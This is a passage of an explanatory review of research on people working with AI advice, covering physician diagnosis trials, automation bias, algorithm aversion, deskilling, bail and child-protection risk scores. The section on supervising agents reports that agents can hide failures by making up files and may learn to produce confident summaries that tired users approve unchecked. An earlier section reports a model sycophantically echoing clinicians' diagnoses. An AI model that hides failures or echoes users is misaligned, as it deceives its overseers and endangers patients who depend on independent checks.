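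Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers:

| What participants received | Results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations help people only if they can find out which ones accompany right answers. For example, someone identifying birds might learn that the AI is usually right when it points to the beak and often wrong when it points to the background. Without feedback, both explanations could seem equally convincing.

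This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the estimate is based on 24 results. The comparison is also correlational, because none of the studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants. The studies with feedback may therefore have had easier tasks or keener participants. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other characteristics of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they agree that only an experiment can show that feedback was the cause.

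However, their estimate could be too low, because most studies reported average scores for the whole session, including the early cases, before participants had learned anything. In three studies with records of each decision, participants moved towards the better-performing AI over time if they had useful signals about when it was right.

Even if feedback works in a laboratory, it is often late or missing in critical decisions such as cancer screening and bail. A hospital could instead train its doctors on old cases with known outcomes, though the training would go out of date when the program changed.

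### Doctors with GPT-4

A doctor using a language model for diagnosis can question it and ask for its reasons, instead of getting only a label and a percentage. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether this helps. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources, and each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

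The physicians' median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, so access made almost no measurable difference. GPT-4 alone, given a prompt that the researchers had carefully developed, scored 92%.

The trial was small, so physicians with GPT-4 could plausibly score anywhere from four points worse to eight points better than those without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The score for GPT-4 alone came from only three runs through the six cases. The grading may also have favoured GPT-4, since a language model can write out evidence for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while a busy physician may leave some of it out.

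Goh and colleagues suggested that training physicians to write better prompts might help. The simplest reason it might is that physicians didn't give the model enough information. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* tested this explanation using chat logs from two randomised trials. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts of it or wrote a summary, and others used the chatbot like a search engine. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. Physicians who gave the model the whole case apparently still didn't make full use of its answers.

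The result also depends on the task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a separate trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, but they took about two minutes longer per case. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), however, adding a physician gave no automatic advantage over GPT-4 alone.

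### Comparing two opinions

Several of the same researchers then tried to design a better way of working together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician. It then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis, and the clinician could discuss the summary before giving a final answer. Of the seventy clinicians who took part, some saw the AI's opinion first, and others had to commit to their own answer before seeing it.

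Clinicians averaged 75% using conventional resources, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results, and this comparison uses 87% because it is an average, like the clinicians' scores. Clinicians with AI came close to the AI alone but didn't beat it. The gap was not statistically significant, but with only 30 answers from the AI alone, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

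This is much better than the two-point gain in Goh and colleagues' trial, which used the same cases and scoring. GPT-4 alone performed about as well in both trials, so a stronger model doesn't explain the difference. The structured comparison probably helped, but the clinicians' greater experience with AI in the later trial may have too. Those who received a second opinion also got another attempt at the case, and some might have improved their answers just by looking again.

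The order of the opinions affected the AI as well. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it saw the clinician's answers first, and 3% of the time when it answered first. It sometimes leaned towards the clinician's view even when it was told to ignore it. Everett and colleagues connect this with *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. This tendency undermines a second opinion, because a clinician may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when the AI has partly copied her answer. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer, even if the clinician sees the analysis only after giving her own.

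Showing the AI's opinion first raised scores on the final diagnosis and next steps by about nine points. A review of 52 clinical studies, summarised in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, similarly found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. These gains may not come from better judgement of the advice. If the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, giving it more influence will tend to raise scores even if they simply copy it, but that added influence would do harm in cases where the AI is wrong.

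### Trials with newer models

In some trials, stronger models have widened the gap between AI alone and people using it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Participants listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

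Participants in this trial gave up only one of their 69 original right answers because of bad advice. They had more trouble accepting good advice. In 178 cases they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but they corrected only 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Even if GPT-5 had been wrong in all 69 cases where they were right at first, keeping every right answer couldn't have made up for those 93 errors.

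Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar imbalance among 46 physicians answering questions about skin disease. The AI searched medical sources and cited them with its answer. With the AI's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the counts in the paper imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time.

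| Situation | Physician ended up right | Physician ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, AI right | 110 | 61 |
| Physician right at first, AI wrong | 31 | 17 |

These physicians met the usual standard for appropriate reliance but still did worse than the AI, because they rejected correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes in 61 cases and correctly overrode the AI in only 31. In six other cases, they changed a right answer even though the AI agreed with it.

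Even experienced doctors with AI advice can do worse than the AI alone. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, tested 42 orthopaedic physicians on 40 rare diseases, with and without help from a model that diagnosed 36 of them correctly (90%). With the model's help, accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones, so both groups remained less accurate than the model. The study had no control group, and the physicians saw the same cases twice on the same day, so some of the improvement could have come from having more time to think.

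In a trial of a weaker tool, physicians with AI advice did no better than the AI alone or physicians without the advice. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the randomised trial, which tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. Johannes Knitza and colleagues gave 82 physicians three published cases of rheumatic disease. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with the tool and 35.0% without it. The tool alone was also right in 33.3% of cases.

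The physicians using Prof. Valmed had been right in only 22% of cases before they consulted it, and their accuracy then rose only to the level of the tool. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, which exceeded their accuracy by much more than before. The researchers saw substantial overreliance and little underreliance, the opposite of the kidney trial. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists, and doctors who know little about a disease may have few grounds for rejecting a confident suggestion. With the tool, physicians took an average of 94 seconds per case instead of 206. The study used only three cases, so a different choice of diseases could have changed the result.

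### When the pair does win

Synergy can also occur when the AI is much better than the people using it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave three cases to 68 medical students. The students named the right disease first in 32.4% of cases without AI and 77.5% with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o alone did so in 71.6%.

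The students with AI gave six more correct answers than GPT-4o out of 102, and their whole advantage came from one case. In that case, a 20-year-old woman had rheumatoid arthritis, but GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. GPT-4o was right in six of 34 attempts, while 18 of the 34 students with AI gave the right final answer. On the other two cases, the students did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

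The AI's advice led some students away from the correct diagnosis, even in the case that produced the synergy. Before seeing the advice, 25 of the 34 students had correctly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis, but seven fewer were right afterwards. Two students kept their correct diagnosis after asking GPT-4o about the age limit for the juvenile disease. The students and the model still did better together overall because each had information the other lacked.

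Other research confirms that doctors and language models can make different mistakes, which makes it useful to combine their diagnoses. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a 2025 study in which Nikolas Zöller and colleagues collected diagnoses from clinicians and language models and combined them with a fixed method. The mixed groups were more accurate than clinicians or models alone. The clinicians contributed their own diagnoses and did not have to decide whether to believe the AI.

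Most of these diagnosis trials probably understate the advantage doctors get from seeing patients in person, because the doctor and the AI read the same written case. If doctors examined real patients, there would be more broken-leg cases for them to find, in which they know something important that the AI doesn't. They would still have to distinguish those cases from the many others in which the AI was right and they were wrong.

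## Why do people accept wrong advice and reject right advice?

Participants in the kidney trial often kept a wrong answer after GPT-5 had shown them the right one, while physicians using Prof. Valmed followed the tool too readily. Researchers call the tendency to follow an automated system when it is wrong *automation bias*. One reason people reject good advice is *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than people. The same people can accept wrong advice and reject right advice in a single experiment.

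### Trials with planted errors

A good AI rarely makes mistakes, so researchers often plant some to study how people respond without needing a great many cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's real suggestions, and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

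Physicians given accurate advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. Statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages understate the effect of the errors, because three of the six cases in the flawed set had sound advice. If the physicians who received that set matched the others on the three sound cases, they scored about 62% on the three with errors. The training didn't fully protect physicians from the errors. The trial had no untrained group and no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the training helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

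The AI failed much more drastically in a study of heart sounds that *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

The physicians made both kinds of mistake. When the AI was right 90% of the time, they scored less than the 90% they would have got by copying it, so they must have rejected some of its right answers. When it was always wrong, they had to override it to be right, and about 42% of their answers were wrong. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked them directly.

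The study has limits, as Neely acknowledges. It tested one skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Real systems also rarely fail so abruptly, although a slower decline would probably be even harder to notice. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which may have made the sounds harder to classify regardless of what the AI suggested.

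### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

Long before doctors had AI advice, Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people would be poor at noticing such failures. She wrote about operators in factories and cockpits whose main job had become watching automatic controls. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

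Even an alert operator may be unable to check an automatic system's decisions. A company installs the system because it makes some decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check those decisions. An operator whose judgement wasn't good enough to make them may not be able to tell which ones are wrong. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it, so operators see no trend until it is beyond control.

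Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, measured how much more often people miss items when they are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on searching luggage at an airport. When half of the images contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Later experiments from the same laboratory indicated that when targets were rare, people could distinguish images with and without them just as well, but were more willing to answer that nothing was there. A radiologist checking a program that is wrong on 1% of scans is looking for errors that are just as rare, and usually much harder to see than a tool in luggage.

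### The pull of the first answer

*Anchoring* is the influence of the first answer people see on their final answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

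| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Ten correct suggestions in a row had given them a good reason to trust the product, so anchoring probably wasn't the only cause.

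A cleaner test changes only when people see the advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's answers with the X-ray, and others had to record their own first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised an answer when the AI disagreed, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion on the disagreement.

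Radiologists who answered first apparently anchored on their own answers instead of the AI's. Anchoring was minimal for findings that could threaten the animal's life, perhaps because the radiologists looked at those more carefully. The AI in this study was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answers first did slightly better overall, although they also accepted more of its mistakes. In Everett and colleagues' study, clinicians also did better when they saw the AI's opinion first.

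### Making people think first

Asking for an answer before showing the advice is a form of *cognitive forcing*, interrupting a quick judgement so that a person has to think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms on 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, workers picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, gave suggestions with explanations. In the forcing conditions, workers had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

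The table shows how often workers picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is estimated from the other two, using the fact that the AI was right in three-quarters of the meals, and doesn't come from the paper.

| Meals | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, workers did far worse with explanations than with no AI, and forcing made up less than half of the difference. Forcing also seems to have made them reject more good suggestions, so their overall accuracy barely changed. It would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong suggestion did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

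People tended to dislike the designs that protected them most. The benefits also varied between people. The harder task was to choose both the right ingredient and its best replacement when the AI was wrong. Forcing raised success on this task from 2% to 11% among workers who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, success rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

In the heart-sound study, deciding first didn't help even when the AI was always wrong. According to Neely, physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians divided between the groups, this difference may be due to chance, so it doesn't show that deciding first does harm. A first answer protects people only if it is good and they are willing to keep it. The mismatched cues may have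 left many physicians unsure of what they had heard, which would have given them little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's.

### Distrust after a visible mistake

People reject good advice not only because they anchor on their own answer, but also because they lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast how well business students had done, using data from the students' applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

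Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise. They measured the influence of the advice as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 70 kg, receives the advice "80 kg" and settles on 74 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.4. People gave identical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people. But experienced national-security forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which lowered the forecasters' accuracy.

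The two results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail. Their preference for it also weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. People tend to give any adviser too little weight, and Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed in 2000 that this happens because people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. That could explain much of what happened in the kidney trial, even if no one there had a special dislike of machines.

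Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, reconcile a much larger body of research, which MIT Sloan puts at more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each situation and how much the task seemed to need a personal approach. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personalisation. They were averse to it when either condition failed, as co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' result if seeing a mistake makes an algorithm look less capable. It also suggests that a patient might welcome a program that reads her scan but object to one that decides her treatment.

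On average, people lean slightly against AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average difference of −0.21 standard deviations, but responses varied with the task and even with what researchers called the AI. They argue that resistance is changing quickly and is often a product of how researchers study it. Their review covers attitudes to AI in general, so it doesn't show whether people reject the particular answers they should accept.

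Some people resist a machine because of how it changes their job. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Skill gave operators status and the confidence that they could take over, and only monitoring a machine threatened both. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing small adjustments might reduce resistance with little loss of accuracy.

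### Who gets blamed

A doctor may also follow advice she believes is wrong, because overriding it is riskier for her. Suppose either she or the AI is right, but not both, and she thinks the probability that the AI is wrong is *q*. She would receive one unit of blame for a mistake she shares with the AI and 1.5 units for a mistaken override. Her expected blame is then *q* if she follows the AI and 1.5(1 − *q*) if she overrides it, so overriding is better for her only when *q* is above 60%. If *q* is 55%, she can expect less blame for following the advice, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

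Experiments with mock juries suggest that this fear is reasonable. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. When the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, 78.7% sided with the patient's family. Jurors were less likely to side against the radiologist if the AI had missed the problem too.

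Fear of blame probably makes doctors more likely to accept an AI's alarms than to accept its reassurances about an image they find suspicious. A patient harmed by a missed cancer has an obvious reason to sue, while a healthy patient sent for an extra scan usually doesn't. Bernstein worries that this will lead to more unnecessary tests. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they saw the AI's error rate, so a court could reduce the problem by making sure jurors know how often the AI raises false alarms.

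### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who has the time and the incentive to overrule a program still needs the skill to know when it is wrong. Bainbridge argued that operators lose this skill by not using it, because physical skills fade, memory depends on frequent use, and judgement develops through practice with feedback. She thought the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was not possible, training them on simulators.

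The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

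This result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and a missed adenoma can grow into cancer. But the study compared two periods of a few months each, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. The decline was also very fast for a loss of skill. Doctors used to the AI pointing things out may instead have searched less carefully without it, which might be easier to reverse.

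In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. This is stronger evidence of cause, but it concerns people failing to acquire a skill, not experts losing one. Among the developers who used AI, those who asked it to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

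Some doctors doubt that such losses of skill matter in the long run. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying that young surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology became able to handle many of those complications itself. Eric Poon of Duke Health is more worried, and observes that clinicians are already uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable.

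Chehade's argument holds when better technology removes the need for the old skill. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the program's mistakes still needs that skill as long as the program makes mistakes that doctors could catch. Those mistakes will become rarer as the program improves, so doctors will get less practice at finding them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

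### Supervising AI agents

AI agents make most of these problems worse because they take many actions in a row, often faster than anyone can review them. The central claim of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to do her own task while following the agent's plan, judging each step and predicting its consequences. Repeated requests for approval lead to *approval fatigue*, in which she keeps clicking yes but stops paying close attention to what she is approving.

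Experienced people take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu studied developers who supervise coding agents in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that agents can hide failures, for example by making up files.

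Poor supervision could then affect how agents behave, because developers train them partly on people's approval. For example, a tired user might approve a confident summary without checking the work behind it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later users will have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility. It would be weaker if developers independently checked the approved work.

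Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that judging a web page is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. The second is that better explanations and logs may make supervision easier. They agree, but point out that a tired person may not read them. The third is that AI may become so well aligned that nobody needs to supervise it. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on people's preferences can't achieve it if those people are poor judges of the work.

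The reply about adaptation is the weakest of the three. Berger and colleagues found signs that people can learn when to trust an AI if they get useful feedback. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for declining ability comes from other uses of automation or from people's accounts of working with agents. Nobody seems to have followed a group of agent supervisors for a year and measured whether they got worse at finding errors.

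Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen remedies, including breaks, rotating staff, regular work without AI, and keeping the job of reviewer away from anyone who benefits from an approval, but they don't test any of them. Their list includes the test with planted errors that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also proposed. Neely recommends this test for any company that claims to have human oversight. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) avoided this problem in the luggage task by using short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback, which helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards without feedback. A hospital could similarly give its radiologists practice sets full of known program errors without changing the live advice.

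Another remedy worked in a randomised trial with physicians, again by Qazi's group. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating of its advice, averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

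The ratings showed physicians which suggestions three other models had flagged as doubtful, so they were more than a general reminder to be careful. The method may therefore work less well on an AI's natural mistakes, because other models can probably detect an error a researcher inserted more easily than one they would have made themselves. A favorable rating on a shared mistake would give the physician another reason to accept it.

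## What has happened where courts, clinics, agencies and armies use algorithms?

Physicians in an experiment know that their answers can't harm anyone, and the researchers usually know the right answers. In a bail court or a child protection office, decisions can harm people, and researchers have to judge them by what happened afterwards, which they often see only in part. The best evidence comes from judges setting bail, social workers choosing which families to investigate, and radiologists screening for breast cancer. Evidence from war is much poorer, but a strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 shows how serious the consequences of military decisions can be.

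### A risk score in one judge's court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant on a promise to return to court, called a signature bond, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in which the judge made every decision and saw the PSA's output for about half of the defendants.

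| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and PSA agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the recommendation brought the judge's decisions a little closer to it but barely changed how often the judge demanded cash.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, the problem that also affected the New York bail simulation. If the judge demands cash, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and about 800 of them would behave well on a signature bond. The judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these 800 without the PSA and to 620 with it, so the judge demands cash unnecessarily from 200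 people in the first half and 180 in the second. Court records show the 600 and the 620 but not the 800. The researchers can still compare the two halves, because the difference would be 20 even if the true number were 850.

In the trial, the judge made about as many mistakes with the PSA as without it. The PSA decided no cases alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. That range was narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. Llama 3, an outdated language model, was too harsh in the same way when given the same facts.

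Whether harshness is a fault depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The data favour the judge over the PSA if demanding cash unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. For releasing someone who then commits a new violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data are inconclusive.

These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. They come from a single judge, who may have learned some of the PSA's approach and applied it to defendants whose scores were hidden. An earlier analysis by Imai, Jiang and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), likewise found little overall effect, but it found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk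 ratings. According to the review *Man and Machine* (2026), such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared the decisions of 62 judges in 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Every judge received an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain, which the judge could overrule for any reason. The judges overruled about 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

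A judge might overrule the algorithm only because she wants to release more people than it recommends. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 20% of those she releases miss court or are arrested again. If that rate would have been 17% had she released the 80% with the lowest risk scores, her overrides raised it by three percentage points.

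Some of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges more or less at random, so the researchers could see how misconduct among defendants with similar scores changed from strict judges to lenient ones, and extend that trend to a judge who released everyone.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, about six people, did better. Across all the judges, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

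The stronger and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more importance on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

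The study's main weakness is that the algorithm's results are estimates, though they held up when made in several ways. A new arrest also depends partly on where the police are looking. Since every judge had the algorithm, the study can't show whether the weaker judges would have done even worse without it.

The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that the algorithm was good in one city and bad in Dane County. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including its cutoff between bond and bail. A formula can rank people well and still have too strict a cutoff. A county with such a formula could keep the scores and move the cutoff, but it would have to decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake.

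### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has used government records to give them a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether the child will enter foster care or be the subject of another report. They still decide, but need a supervisor's approval to drop a case if the predicted risk of foster care is in the highest band.

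After the launch, the county discovered that the program had been reading some entries in the records as zero, which made some families' scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low, and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the screen, families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whatever their correct score. When investigators visited the families whose scores were too low, they opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others, so these families seem to have been in real difficulty.

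Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the families the program put in the highest band, and 57% of those who didn't belong there. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop these cases, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

The workers didn't ignore the score altogether, though doing so could have produced the same pattern. After the launch, the share of the highest-risk cases that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed about the same. They apparently used the score as one piece of evidence among several.

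De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this worked because workers still had the call itself and could see the correct entries in the original records on another screen, and because most had learned to read those records before the program existed. This limits how far the result applies. The records helped workers catch a program that misread the facts, but a program that reads every fact correctly and weighs them badly would be harder to catch. New workers who have always had a score might also miss more errors. The fault was an accident rather than an experiment, and most of the errors it caused were small.

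### A score that helped even though workers didn't follow it

A randomised trial in Colorado tested whether such a score protects children. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children reported to one county's child protection service between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random half of the households, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. The score was based mostly on the family's history with the service and did not use the new allegation.

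The researchers also used hospital records to measure harm, because these didn't depend on the social workers. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (*p* = 0.046).

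Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they had the score, and having it did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. Yet they seem to have chosen better with it. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, and on 6% when it didn't. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also ended up in hospital less often when the team had the score.

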